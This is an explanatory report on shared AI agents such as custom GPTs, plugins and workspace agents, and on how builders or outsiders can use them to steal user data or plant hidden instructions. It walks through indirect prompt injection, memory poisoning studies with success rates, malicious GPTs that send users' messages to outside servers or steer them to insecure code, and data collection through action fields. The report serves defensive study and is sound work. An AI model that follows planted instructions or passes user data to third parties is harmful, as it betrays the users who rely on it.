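# Shared AI agents (custom GPTs and their successors) as a route for data theft and for hidden instructions that reach other users

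## Shared agents and the people who control them

A shared agent is an AI assistant that one person, the builder, sets up and other people use. The builder writes its instructions, attaches documents to it and chooses which outside services it can reach. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for one job, such as answering questions about a staff handbook. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since added workspace agents and plugins. Google has Gems, and Microsoft has Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build agents for their staff or customers.

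Sharing an agent saves work because nobody has to explain the job to the model again. It also means that users rely on instructions they did not write and often cannot read. Someone who pastes a contract into a custom GPT is trusting both OpenAI, which runs the model, and whoever built the GPT. A malicious builder could have the agent send the contract to an outsider, which security researchers call exfiltration, or write instructions that quietly shape the answers every user gets. People other than the builder can also get text into an agent.

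### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a continuation. It has no separate socket for rules and another for material. When a user sends a message to a shared agent, the software around the model gathers everything the model may need and joins it into one sequence, which typically holds:

- the platform's own rules, from the company that runs the model
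- the builder's instructions
- passages from the attached documents that match the question
- results from tools, such as a web page or an email that the agent has just fetched
- the user's message, along with the earlier turns of the conversation

Special markers show where each part of the model's input begins, and developers train their models to rank the platform's instructions above the builder's and the builder's above the user's, and to treat fetched text as material with no authority. This works most of the time, but the model has learned the ranking, and no rule in the surrounding software enforces it. By contrast, a well-written program sends a database a command separately from the name a customer typed into a form, so the database never runs the name as a command. Nobody has an equally firm separation for language models. A model has to process the meaning of a document to summarise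 it, including any instructions the document contains. Whether it then follows those instructions depends on its training, the wording and the context.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text from someone who has no authority over it. In direct prompt injection, the person chatting with the agent types the text, usually to get past a rule set by the platform or the builder. In indirect prompt injection, the agent reads the text while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page about growing tomatoes, where one sentence asks AI assistants to end with a remark about penguins. If the agent complies, it has followed an instruction from the page's author, who had no authority in the conversation, and the user may not know why the summary mentions penguins.

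Vendors do build defences. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes built-in safeguards that help agents follow their instructions when they encounter misleading outside content, including prompt injection. It is about right to say that these safeguards help, but it would be too strong to say that they always work.

A hostile builder writes an agent to harm its users or take their data. Because the builder has authority over the agent, harmful lines in the builder's instructions are not prompt injection under the definition above. A safeguard that keeps an agent following its builder's instructions does not protect users from a hostile builder. Those users depend on the platform's rules, any checks the store or directory makes, and any settings their employer has applied.

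### What a custom GPT contains

Custom GPTs will be retired within days, but most parts of the newer products have a counterpart in custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, a help page for builders, covers each of a GPT's parts.

A custom GPT's instructions define what it should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. The builder writes these embedded instructions once, and OpenAI applies them to every conversation anyone has with that GPT.

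The user first sees the GPT's name, a short description and the conversation starters, which are example prompts on the opening screen. The builder writes these and the instructions separately, and no technical mechanism makes them match. A GPT that advertises help with tax forms could therefore have instructions about something else.

Knowledge files are documents that the builder attaches for the model to draw on when it answers. A builder can attach up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each. OpenAI advises builders to keep reference material in these files and to put rules and tone in the instructions, but a file can still contain sentences phrased as orders. When the software retrieves such a passage, the model receives it in the same stream of text as everything else. A builder who attaches a document written by somebody else is therefore letting that person's words into the agent.

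Capabilities are built-in tools that the builder switches on: web search, image generation, a drafting pane called Canvas, and a tool that runs code and analyses data. Web search matters most here because it brings in pages that neither the builder nor the user wrote.

The last part is the connection to other services, which a GPT can make through apps or actions, but not both at once. Apps are links to services such as email or Slack. The GPT can use the apps available to the user, and ChatGPT may ask the user to connect an account or confirm a step. Actions are calls to an outside web service that the builder defines. The difference matters a great deal when judging a GPT, because an app connects to a known service with its own permissions, while an action connects to a server the builder chooses, which may well be the builder's own.

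How much a GPT can learn about its user depends partly on where the conversation starts. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, GPTs do not use saved memory, the user's personal settings for ChatGPT or previous conversations. On the web, however, a user can type @ to bring a GPT into an existing chat, which keeps its context. Someone who has been discussing a blood test with ordinary ChatGPT and then calls in a GPT to tidy the wording should assume that the GPT can read the earlier discussion.

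### Builder, user, administrator

In a company, "the builder" is often several people. ChatGPT's business and education plans organise members into workspaces, where a GPT's owner can let colleagues chat with it, view its settings or edit it. Anyone with editing rights can change what the model reads in everybody else's conversations, so every editor counts as a builder for security purposes. A GPT can also stay in use after the owner who knew the reasons for its instructions has left. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, if the workspace removes a GPT's owner in the normal way, ownership passes to one of the workspace's own owners, and ChatGPT marks the GPT as unassigned so that someone can review it.

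Users supply the data, which is the valuable part. They type, upload files, connect accounts and approve or refuse requests based mostly on the agent's name and description.

Workspace administrators decide who can create and edit GPTs and how widely members can share them. They also decide whether members can use any GPT from outside the organisation, only approved ones, or none. A workspace can restrict actions to a list of permitted web domains, and if the list is empty, GPTs made in that workspace cannot use actions. Some of these settings apply only to GPTs that members build in the workspace. For example, the switch that turns apps off does not affect third-party GPTs. People with personal accounts have no administrator to make these choices for them.

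OpenAI promises users that "GPT builders cannot view individual conversations that users have with their GPTs." This protects users, but most would probably take it to mean that the builder never learns what they typed, which may not hold when a GPT uses apps or outside web services. According to the same help page, ChatGPT may then send relevant parts of the user's input to the third party, and whether it asks first depends on the setup. OpenAI adds that it does not audit or control what those services do with the data.

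The promise covers only what ChatGPT shows to builders. A builder who also runs the server that an action calls receives whatever data the action sends, without opening a conversation in ChatGPT. How well the promise protects users therefore depends on how much of a conversation can leave this way, and on how much the user finds out when it does.

The promise that builders cannot view conversations also does not cover employers. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, organisations can access conversations with GPTs for oversight through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, so someone else at work may be able to read a staff member's conversations even if the GPT's builder cannot.

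### From GPTs to plugins

The first ChatGPT plugins, released in March 2023, were programs that developers wrote and ran outside ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPTs at its developer conference that November and said anyone could build one by chatting. Just before Christmas, the company emailed plugin developers to ask them to turn their plugins into GPTs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023) suggested that security was part of the motive. Researchers had told Wired that plugins could expose people's chat histories and personal information and run code on their machines. The GPT Store, a public catalogue of GPTs, opened in January 2024.

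Workspace agents, which OpenAI called an evolution of GPTs, followed on 22 April 2026. They run in the cloud on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can work unattended, either on a schedule or in response to requests in Slack. They can write and run code, and they have memory, so a team can improve an agent by correcting it in conversation. Builders can require an agent to ask permission before a sensitive step such as sending an email.

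At that point OpenAI planned to let people convert their GPTs into workspace agents. According to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026), OpenAI announced on 11 September that it would retire custom GPTs and move builders to plugins instead. The term "plugin" has changed meaning and now refers to a package of skills and connected apps. A skill is a file of reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the assistant loads when a task needs it.

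The Italian daily Il Sole 24 Ore described the change as architectural. A custom GPT held instructions, knowledge, tools and connections in a single container. Plugins separate these layers, so that the skill describes how to do the work, the app supplies data and actions, and ordinary ChatGPT runs the conversation. If a hundred GPTs in a company used the same customer database, the company no longer needs to set up that connection a hundred times.

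OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs in stages. By the end of the summer, personal accounts could no longer create them. Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, except for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. The remaining custom GPTs and their pages will become unavailable on 11 December 2026, but users will keep their old conversations.

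FedRAMP workspaces and Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral get more time, but it is unclear how much. OpenAI's help pages from late October give 11 February 2027. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide whose author checked the vendors' pages on 4 December, gives 28 February. The later date is probably the current one, since OpenAI has changed this timetable before, postponing the end of GPT creation in Enterprise workspaces from 25 September to 26 October. OpenAI tells customers to go by the notice for their own workspace, and it would be rash to plan past 11 February unless that notice gives the later date.

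Google will similarly replace Gems with skills, no sooner than 1 March 2027 for business customers and 1 June 2027 for education, Comms With AI reports. Personal accounts lose Gems sooner. *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* (Komando, 2026) says that personal Gems became read-only in November and disappear in mid-December. Copilot Studio agents have no such deadline, and Microsoft's Copilot now accepts skill files as well.

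For a while, an organisation may run all of these at once. They differ in who can change them, who can use them and how far they reach.

| Kind of agent | Who can edit it | Who can use it | What it can connect to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom GPT | Its owner and anyone with editing rights | Invited people, a workspace, anyone with the link, or the public through the GPT Store | Web search, plus either apps or actions |
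| Plugin (with its skills) | Its creator, and workspace owners or administrators with permission; for a plugin synced from an outside source, whoever controls that source | People who install it, or whose administrator installs it for them | Connected apps and other outside tools, some running on the user's own computer; a skill on its own needs no connection |
| Workspace agent | Its builder, within administrators' rules on who may build | Colleagues, in ChatGPT or Slack | Connected apps, files, code and memory, including on a schedule |
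| Copilot Studio agent | Its maker (Microsoft's word for builder), co-authors and administrators | Chosen colleagues, a whole organisation, or the public if the maker allows it | Microsoft 365 content, websites and a large catalogue of connectors to other services |
| Gem | Its owner and people with editing rights; nobody on personal accounts since November 2026 | The owner and people who receive a share; on personal accounts, nobody now | Attached files, including documents in Google Drive |

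Plugins change how hidden instructions can reach users, which the plugin row does not make obvious. A user of a custom GPT had to go to it or call it by name. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins whenever they are relevant to a request, and an administrator can install a plugin for a whole workspace at once. The reach is narrower in one respect, because a skill runs only when its description matches the user's request rather than on every message, as Stainton (2026) points out in *Custom GPTs are retiring*. But a skill can also run in an ordinary chat, when the user isn't thinking about it or its author.

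### What survives the move

OpenAI offers builders a migration button that moves some parts of a GPT and drops others. The instructions become a skill, knowledge files become reference files, and connected apps carry over. The new plugin may not behave as the GPT did, and OpenAI recommends testing it on the usual tasks. After migration, the old GPT remains usable until its retirement date, but its builder can no longer edit it.

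Actions do not move, so a builder who relied on one has to rebuild the connection. Based on OpenAI's documentation, Digital Matters expects that to mean a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. This takes a developer, and in Enterprise workspaces it may also take an administrator's consent, because the permission to create plugins with MCP servers is off by default. The choice of model, unpublished drafts and past conversations do not move either.

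The migration has mixed effects on security. It removes the old actions, which could connect a GPT directly to its builder's own server, and that connection stays cut until someone deliberately builds a replacement. The instructions, however, carry over. If they contained something that users would have objected to, the migrated skill very likely contains it too, and a team moving dozens of GPTs in a hurry has little time to read each one's instructions.

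A migrated plugin starts out private, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. Builders can share the new plugin with colleagues in their workspace by invitation, by link or through the workspace's directory. To share it more widely, they can submit it for review and possible publication in the public directory, or download it as a ZIP file and pass it on directly, according to OpenAI's notice to users as reported in enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026). People who only used someone else's GPT cannot migrate it themselves and have to wait to hear from its builder. If the builder sends them a ZIP file, which may not have gone through the directory's review, they must decide again whether to trust the builder.

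## Tracing how one instruction reaches every user

Anyone assessing a shared agent can start by listing every place where text enters it, then ask who can write there, whom the text reaches and how long it lasts. Some text is persistent, meaning that it keeps affecting later conversations without anyone entering it again, so one instruction can affect hundreds of people who never saw it.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists most of what a workspace agent can draw on: its instructions, attached files, memory, connected apps, MCP servers, messages in its Slack channels, schedules and triggers, and files it has produced. Most other shared agents have fewer of these inputs. The inputs fall into four groups: the agent's definition, the files and sources it consults, its memory, and the conversation in progress.

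### The agent's definition

An agent's definition is whatever the model receives regardless of what the user asks, mostly the embedded instructions. Text in the definition has the widest reach because it enters every user's conversations until somebody edits it. According to OpenAI, changes to a custom GPT stay in a draft until the editor selects Update, and an editor can restore an earlier version afterwards. A user who had good results from a GPT last month therefore knows little about its current instructions.

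The owner and every editor can change a GPT's settings, while a reviewer needs only permission to view them. Someone can also regain write access without anyone granting it. According to OpenAI, if a company removes a GPT's creator and later adds that person back, ownership can return to them automatically.

A workspace agent's definition spans several fields. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder can add skills and write extra instructions for each Slack channel and each schedule. Channel instructions reach only the people in that channel, while a schedule's instructions apply to runs that may be unattended. A reviewer who reads only the main instructions would miss the skills and these extra instructions.

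ChatGPT's permissions may not list everyone who can change a plugin. A workspace administrator can import a catalogue of plugins from a repository on GitHub, a site where teams store and edit code, and ChatGPT then checks it for changes every day. Anyone who can merge changes into that repository can rewrite a skill that colleagues already have installed, even with no editing rights in ChatGPT. OpenAI advises customers to review changes before merging them, because the sync can import new plugins without another step.

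Plugins in the public directory have a different gap. The developer has to upload a new package to change a skill, but ChatGPT picks up changes to the plugin's MCP server automatically, and OpenAI says eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. The server also supplies the model with descriptions of what each tool does, so its operator can change that text without changing the skill.

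### Files and connected sources

The model receives only the passages of a knowledge file that match the user's question, so the number of people a planted sentence reaches depends on the text around it. In a staff handbook, a sentence planted in the section on adoption leave might reach two people a year, while the same sentence in the section on claiming expenses might reach most of the company.

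Only an editor can attach a file to a GPT, but connected sources let many more people supply text to an agent. An agent that searches a shared Drive folder takes in text from everyone who can edit a document there. An agent that reads an inbox takes in text from anyone who can send it an email. The agent's builder may not control who has access to the folder or inbox, or even know who does. A builder can reduce this exposure by narrowing the source. For example, OpenAI lets builders of workspace agents restrict an agent to one Google Doc, so that only the document's editors can supply text through that source.

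An attached copy stays the same until an editor replaces it, so a reviewer who has read it once doesn't need to review it again before then, whereas a connected document can change an hour after the review.

### Memory

OpenAI states that each conversation with a custom GPT starts fresh, so one user can't plant an instruction for the next user just by chatting with the GPT. A hidden instruction that persists has to be in the GPT's definition or in something the GPT retrieves. That could include content from an outside service that stores what one user sends and returns it to another.

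Workspace agents have memory, but its scope depends on where people use them. In ChatGPT, each user has a separate memory with the agent. In Slack, the agent has one memory for each channel where the builder has deployed it, and everyone in the channel shares that memory. The agent does not combine its ChatGPT and Slack memories, according to OpenAI's security overview, current as of 29 April 2026. The Slack arrangement differs from ordinary ChatGPT memory, which OpenAI says belongs to a single account and does not pass to other users, even within the same business workspace.

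A shared channel memory lets one person's words affect what the agent later does for a colleague. If someone posts in a help channel that expense claims now go to a different address, and the agent saves this, it may repeat it weeks later to someone who never saw the message. A builder can have the agent respond to all relevant messages in a channel or only when someone mentions it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* gives the example of an agent that answers automatically in a public help channel. Anyone who can post in that channel could add to the agent's memory, but only if the agent saves what they wrote.

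Researchers have tested shared memory most directly in an attack called MINJA. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests and read the answers. They attacked three kinds of agent, for shopping, medical records and general questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Each agent saved past requests and its reasoning in one memory bank shared by all users, then looked up similar requests to use as worked examples.

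The attacker's requests contained extra text that led the agent to reason as if one patient's data were stored under another patient's name. Over several requests, the attacker shortened this text until the saved records looked like ordinary questions. When another user later asked about the first patient, the agent found these records, copied the reasoning in them and looked up the wrong patient. On average, 98.2% of attempts got a malicious record into memory, and the attack then produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

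Those models are old, and a Slack channel's memory may work differently from a bank of worked examples. The newer evidence comes mostly from agents with a single memory and no other users, but it covers recent models and tracks the planted text for longer. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, each starting with an empty conversation. Their only intervention was to plant one text in a tool's result during the first task. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems, which decide what to save and what to retrieve.

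With a planted text that the researchers had not tuned, and with all tasks from one domain, the results were:

| Stage | Range across the five memory systems |
| --- | --- |
| The system stored the text in some form | 61–99% of runs |
| The system brought it back in a later task | 33–90% of later tasks |
| The agent did what the text asked | 8–21% of later tasks |

The text was easy to store, and most of the protection came afterwards. Even when the memory returned the text, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time. Tuning the text to each memory system raised the bottom row to 9–46%. The agent acted on the text much less often when Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with around fifty sessions of ordinary conversation and mixed tasks from all four domains. It then did so in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with one of the systems. Even rare effects can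 add up over a long run of tasks, and with the system called Memora, the text still took effect at least once in 45% of runs.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, report much higher numbers. They made 700 pairs, each matching an ordinary document with a false memory about the user that an attacker might want an assistant to save. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time, and once an assistant had retrieved one, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests across models. Part of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results comes from the way tests are counted, because the 60–89% leaves out later tasks in which the assistant didn't retrieve the memory. Counted the same way, the tuned texts in *MemoryDojo* worked 29–64% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues also found large differences between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 saving only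 15 of the 200 false memories designed to steer an agent's actions.

OpenAI's workspace agent memory is not among these systems, so the percentages don't transfer to it. It seems safe to conclude that agents often save planted text and sometimes act on it later, and that both rates vary too much between models and memory designs to assume that either is low.

Shared memory can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), researchers gave agents a pool of preferences from several users, labelled each with its owner, and told the agents to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative. The agents still sometimes applied another user's preferences. In one case, the user liked extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent drew on another user's order for a hot version of the same drink. These examples come from an audit of failures, so they don't show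 how often this happens, but they suggest that labelling preferences by owner may not be enough to prevent it.

Keeping each user's memories separate works better against one part of the problem, the leaking of one user's entries to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which a shared memory leaked entries this way. Splitting the memory by user prevented the leaks, as did checking who owned each entry before passing it to the agent. OpenAI's separate memories in ChatGPT amount to a split of this kind. A Slack channel has no such split within it, so its members are exposed to one another.

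### The conversation in progress

Text that a user types or uploads, or that the agent fetches for them, affects that user, and normally only until they start a new chat. Its effect may weaken sooner. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false information in one request and checked whether the agent relied on it up to 20 requests later. When the information stayed in the conversation history, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% as the number of intervening requests grew. When the agent had saved it in a reusable skill, the rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

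The more serious problem is text that gets saved somewhere that outlasts the conversation. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Nanobot, an open-source assistant that can edit its own memory file and list of scheduled tasks. The researchers planted an instruction in an email or document that the agent read during ordinary work, then counted how often five models copied it into one of those files. For the memory file, the rate ranged from 8% of attempts with GPT-5.4 to 67% with Qwen3-235B. The researchers then ran five fresh sessions, and the instruction kept taking effect at roughly the same rate in each, because every session started from the same unchanged file.

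A reviewer should check what an agent can write to as well as what it can read. If the agent can save memories, edit a shared document that it later reads, or change its own schedule, text from a single conversation can remain after that conversation ends and reach more people.

### Counting the conversations

If 300 people each use an agent five times a week, they have 1,500 conversations with it weekly. The number of conversations a piece of text reaches is the number where it could appear, multiplied by the share of those in which the model receives it. An edit to the agent's definition reaches all 1,500, while a planted file that the agent retrieves in one conversation in ten reaches 150. The table also includes a Slack channel where 20 of the 300 people use the agent, and its figures are for an agent that consults its memory in every conversation.

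| Where the text is | Conversations a week | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | 1,500 | An editor changes it |
| Knowledge file, retrieved one time in ten | 150 | An editor removes the file |
| One Slack channel's memory | 100 | Someone deletes the entry |
| One user's memory | 5 | Someone deletes the entry |
| One conversation | 1 | The user starts a new chat |

If every conversation had the same one-in-ten chance of retrieving the file, a user with five conversations a week would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of encountering it at least once that week. The 150 conversations would therefore involve about 123 of the 300 people. After four weeks, the chance would be 88%, or about 264 people. The true figures would be lower because the same few people tend to ask about the same subjects.

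A planted file can affect as many conversations as a bad edit to the agent's instructions if it goes unnoticed for longer. A bad edit that somebody notices after a week affects 1,500 conversations, and so does a planted file that nobody notices for ten weeks. Companies are probably more likely to reread an agent's instructions than page 40 of an attached PDF.

These are counts of conversations that receive the text, and fewer will show any harm. A model may ignore a planted passage. If it followed the passage a quarter of the time, roughly the rate at which the agent in *MemoryDojo* acted on retrieved text, the file would change the outcome of just under 40 conversations a week. An instruction in the definition is much more likely to work, but its author can limit it to certain cases, such as when someone uploads a contract. The edit would still reach all 1,500 conversations, but it would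 be harder to spot because 1,490 of them would look normal.

### Hostile, altered and misled agents

The same bad behaviour can come from three different situations, and each one sends an investigator to a different place.

If the builder is hostile, the harmful text is in the agent's definition, and the version history may show nothing unusual because there may never have been a clean version.

In an altered agent, the builder was honest, but someone with edit rights or a stolen editor account changed its instructions. Users' trust in the builder was justified but didn't protect them. The version history is valuable here because it contains both the change and a good version to restore.

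A misled agent has an honest builder and a clean definition, but text from outside, such as a web page, an email or a poisoned memory, has misled the model. Rereading the definition won't reveal the problem, and restoring an old version won't remove the text from a connected folder or a channel's memory.

Early research on custom GPTs concentrated on the hostile builder. In January 2024, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024), in *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, sorted the threats into three groups and built working examples of each:

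- vulnerability steering, where the GPT talks users into weakening their own security, for instance by installing an outdated version of Java or using unsafe code
- malicious injection, where the GPT hands users code that does direct damage or loads a harmful library
- information theft, where the GPT sends what users type to the builder's server, or gives them a link to a fake login page

In their example of direct theft, a GPT that offered psychological support sent users' messages to an outside server through an action. ChatGPT asked users for permission first, but the researchers expected most to approve without looking at the data. They did not test this on real users.

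Just before the GPT Store opened, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took a broader view in *Opening A Pandora's Box*, using three threat models: a malicious GPT with an innocent user, an innocent GPT with a malicious user, and both malicious. They listed five channels through which data moves (conversation, files, network, commands run as code, and logins to other services) and applied STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of security threat. This produced 26 possible attacks, of which they fully or partly confirmed 19 on the real platform.

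Both taxonomies still describe what a hostile builder can try, but the products have changed. Migrating a GPT to a plugin removes its Actions, which the psychology GPT used to steal data. Newer agents can work through a Slack channel's messages or run overnight on a schedule, which the GPTs of early 2024 did not do. Users also don't have to choose to open an installed plugin, as they did with those GPTs.

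The fourth combination in Tao and colleagues' scheme, an innocent GPT with an innocent user, has also become much more important. They counted it as having no malicious actor. They foresaw that outsiders could interfere, for instance by faking a website that a GPT visits, but classed this under malicious users. People who never open an agent can attack it if it reads email, so a current list needs a row for them.

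### Ranking instructions by source

People often call all three situations prompt injection. The label partly fits the hostile builder, because the user never gave the builder any authority over their contract. To the user, a builder's instruction to copy the contract to an outsider is as much an intrusion as the same instruction on a web page. But the label suggests the wrong remedy, because a model that ranks instructions more strictly by source will follow a hostile builder more reliably.

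The platform's rules outrank the builder's, so a well-trained model may refuse an instruction that plainly breaks them. But many harmful instructions don't look harmful. For example, an agent built to steal data may be told to send what the user typed to an outside service, and an honest booking agent has to do the same.

Antebi and colleagues gave ChatGPT transcripts of their malicious GPTs at work and asked whether anything was wrong. It flagged the bad code and the bad advice but missed the information theft. When they gave it the GPTs' configurations instead, it identified every attack. Current models would probably do better on the transcripts, but a transcript may not contain the evidence. The configuration test included only malicious GPTs, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag harmless ones.

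Ranking instructions by source protects an altered agent no better. The new text carries the builder's authority because it sits in the builder's field, and the model cannot detect that someone else typed it. Protection has to come from control over accounts and edit rights.

Ranking was designed for cases where an agent is misled, and it does help there, but less once the text is in memory. Xu and colleagues wrapped the agent's memory and task list in a marker with an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted. They tested three models, each with planted memories and planted scheduled tasks. The marker reduced how often agents saved planted instructions. Once an instruction was saved, the marker lowered the agent's chance of acting on it in only one of the six combinations, and that drop was within the variation between repeated runs.

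A likely explanation is that the agent wrote the note itself. By the time the agent reads its memory, the information about each note's source is gone, so a note that came from a stranger's email looks the same as one that came from the user. Marking the whole memory as untrusted doesn't restore that information, and a model that fully applied the marker would also have to ignore the user's genuine preferences.

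Two other measures in the same study also worked mainly before the text was saved, if they worked at all. General advice to be careful with stored information cut the rate at which GLM-5 saved planted scheduled tasks from 40% to 3%. It cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate to zero, but Claude also did worse at its real work. Qwen3-235B saved slightly more planted text with the advice than without it. The researchers also told agents that they could inspect and delete suspicious entries, but no agent deleted any. These tests covered only labels and advice added to the model's input, and a model trained to track where each note came from might do better.

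*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, likewise finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. Checking text when it is saved looks more promising. Li and colleagues used a second model to monitor what tools returned and to block unsafe changes to memory and skills. Across four models, this roughly halved the rate of successful attacks, from 31.8% to 16.4%.

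Some planted text contains no instructions to rank. Li and colleagues compared hidden instructions with false facts, such as a wrong product number, and found that false facts succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on average, against 26.8% for plain hidden instructions. In one simulated case, a shop owner asked the agent to delete a discontinued product. The agent followed only the owner's instructions and used the correct tool, but it deleted a different product because an attacker had supplied the product number.

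## Checking what an agent asks for and openly sends out

A hostile builder, or an outsider who has misled an agent, still needs a way to get data out. Some ways are visible: the agent can ask the user for information, ask the user to sign in to an account, or call an outside service that its builder declared in advance. Anyone who can see the agent's settings can check most of these requests before anyone uses the agent.

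### How an action sends data

To create an action, the builder first writes a specification that lists the outside server's address, the operations the server offers (such as searching for recipes), and the fields each operation accepts. Each field has a name and usually a description in ordinary language. The builder must also link to a privacy policy.

When someone uses the GPT, data reaches the server in five steps:

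1. ChatGPT gives the model the specification along with the builder's instructions.
2. The user sends a message, and the model decides from the descriptions whether one of the operations would help.
3. The model fills in that operation's fields with whatever in the conversation seems to match their descriptions.
4. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the call.
5. OpenAI's servers send the completed fields to the outside server, which returns a result for the model to use in its answer.

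The data is then out of OpenAI's control. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT's deletion controls may not extend to copies on other companies' servers.

How much data leaves depends mainly on the third step. Wu and colleagues tested a recipe GPT called Healthy Chef, which had two actions, one belonging to a recipe service and the other to an advertising service. They told it they had chicken breast, broccoli and quinoa, and wanted a low-carb meal because a doctor had found high blood sugar. The recipe service received only the ingredients and the words "low carb". The advertising service received the whole message, including the medical reason, because its action had a field for the context of the conversation.

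The model treats a field's description as an instruction about what to look for. If the description is "city", the model looks for a city. If it is "context" or "the user's original request", almost anything in the message fits, so the model has no basis for leaving anything out.

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, tested this directly. They copied three actions from real GPTs and connected them to their own servers, which displayed whatever arrived:

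- A weather action received the location exactly as the user had typed it. If the user gave no location, it received nothing, and ChatGPT did not add one from the user's internet address.
- An action with a field for the original text received the user's full message. The field's description told the model to mask names and other sensitive details, but it did not.
- A CV-writing action had many fields, for things like contact details, salary and past jobs. The model tried to fill all of them from the message and left a field empty only when it found nothing to put there.

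In the three actions tested, ChatGPT sent nothing beyond what the fields requested, so the specification looks like a good guide to what an action can collect. Three is a small sample, though, and Carrillo and colleagues could not rule out extra identifiers in other kinds of action.

The failed masking matters more for honest builders. Whoever wrote that description seems to have believed that ChatGPT would remove the names. A current model might do better, but asking it to remove names doesn't guarantee that it will, so a builder who needs them to stay private should remove the field or replace it with a narrower one.

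Combining several actions in one GPT can also spread data further than the user expects. The actions share one conversation, so a detail the user gives for one service can end up in a field belonging to another, as the blood sugar result did.

### What GPT builders collected

Several research groups have measured what builders requested through actions. Most of their data comes from 2024, and custom GPTs are about to disappear, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The mechanism is still in use, because an MCP server also presents its tools to the model through named fields and descriptions.

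In May 2024, Wu and colleagues gathered about 119,000 GPTs, which contained 4,592 different actions. They used GPT-4o to sort the field descriptions into types of data, and human reviewers agreed with about 92% of its choices in a sample. The actions collected 145 types of data in 24 categories. Nearly half of the actions collected at least five items, and a fifth collected at least ten.

Among GPTs with actions, 9.1% collected security credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. Most of these credentials were API keys, the codes that let one program use another, while 0.7% of the GPTs collected passwords. One task-management GPT asked users to type their username and password into the chat, saying it needed them for OAuth, a sign-in standard that exists largely so that people don't have to give their passwords to other services.

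Most GPTs had no actions and so could not send data this way. Wu and colleagues found actions in only 4.6% of GPTs, but actions seem to have been more common in widely used GPTs. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 91 of the 500 most popular GPTs (18%) used outside services, 12 of them more than one.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether GPTs needed the data they collected. The researchers sampled 10,000 GPTs in June 2024 and studied 1,568 that used outside services. Of these, 738 (47%) collected users' queries, close to the 46.5% that Wu and colleagues found. A search service needs search terms, but a query can also contain anything else the user typed.

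Wei and colleagues then had a small language model compare 1,293 of the GPTs' stated functions with the data they collected. It flagged 18 GPTs for collecting something unnecessary. The researchers ran these GPTs and confirmed eight cases, six of which involved email addresses. One GPT that made online CVs asked users to choose a password for the finished page, even though the server generated its own. Anyone who reused an old password would have disclosed it unnecessarily.

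Eight is probably an undercount. The model judged necessity partly from the builder's own instructions, so a builder who invented a reason for collecting an email address might well have passed. Some of the flagged services were also offline when the researchers tried them.

Carrillo and colleagues studied the largest collection, 343,122 GPTs, of which 8,192 had actions. They could reliably extract the fields from 5,286 of these, a total of 44,102 fields. A classifier trained on 775 hand-labelled examples put about 35% of the fields in personal or sensitive categories.

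That 35% overstates the risk, because a third of those fields were for web addresses or language settings, which often reveal little. The more worrying kinds were less common. Fields that could take a whole message or conversation made up 11.5% of the total, passwords 1.8%, email addresses 1.5% and medical history 0.2%. But even the rare kinds could affect many people. GPTs that requested CV data had almost a million conversations between them, although users did not necessarily supply a CV in each one.

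The researchers also compared the fields with the builders' privacy policies. In 15% of GPTs, the policy covered all the personal data requested in the fields. In 43%, it covered only some of the data or described it vaguely. In 38%, the policy was missing or inaccessible, or did not mention the data at all. The remaining policies were not in English.

The 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 GPTs it includes requested no personal data. The other 39, about 1% of all GPTs that requested personal data, fully disclosed what they requested. Wu and colleagues counted individual actions and used different definitions, and found that 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

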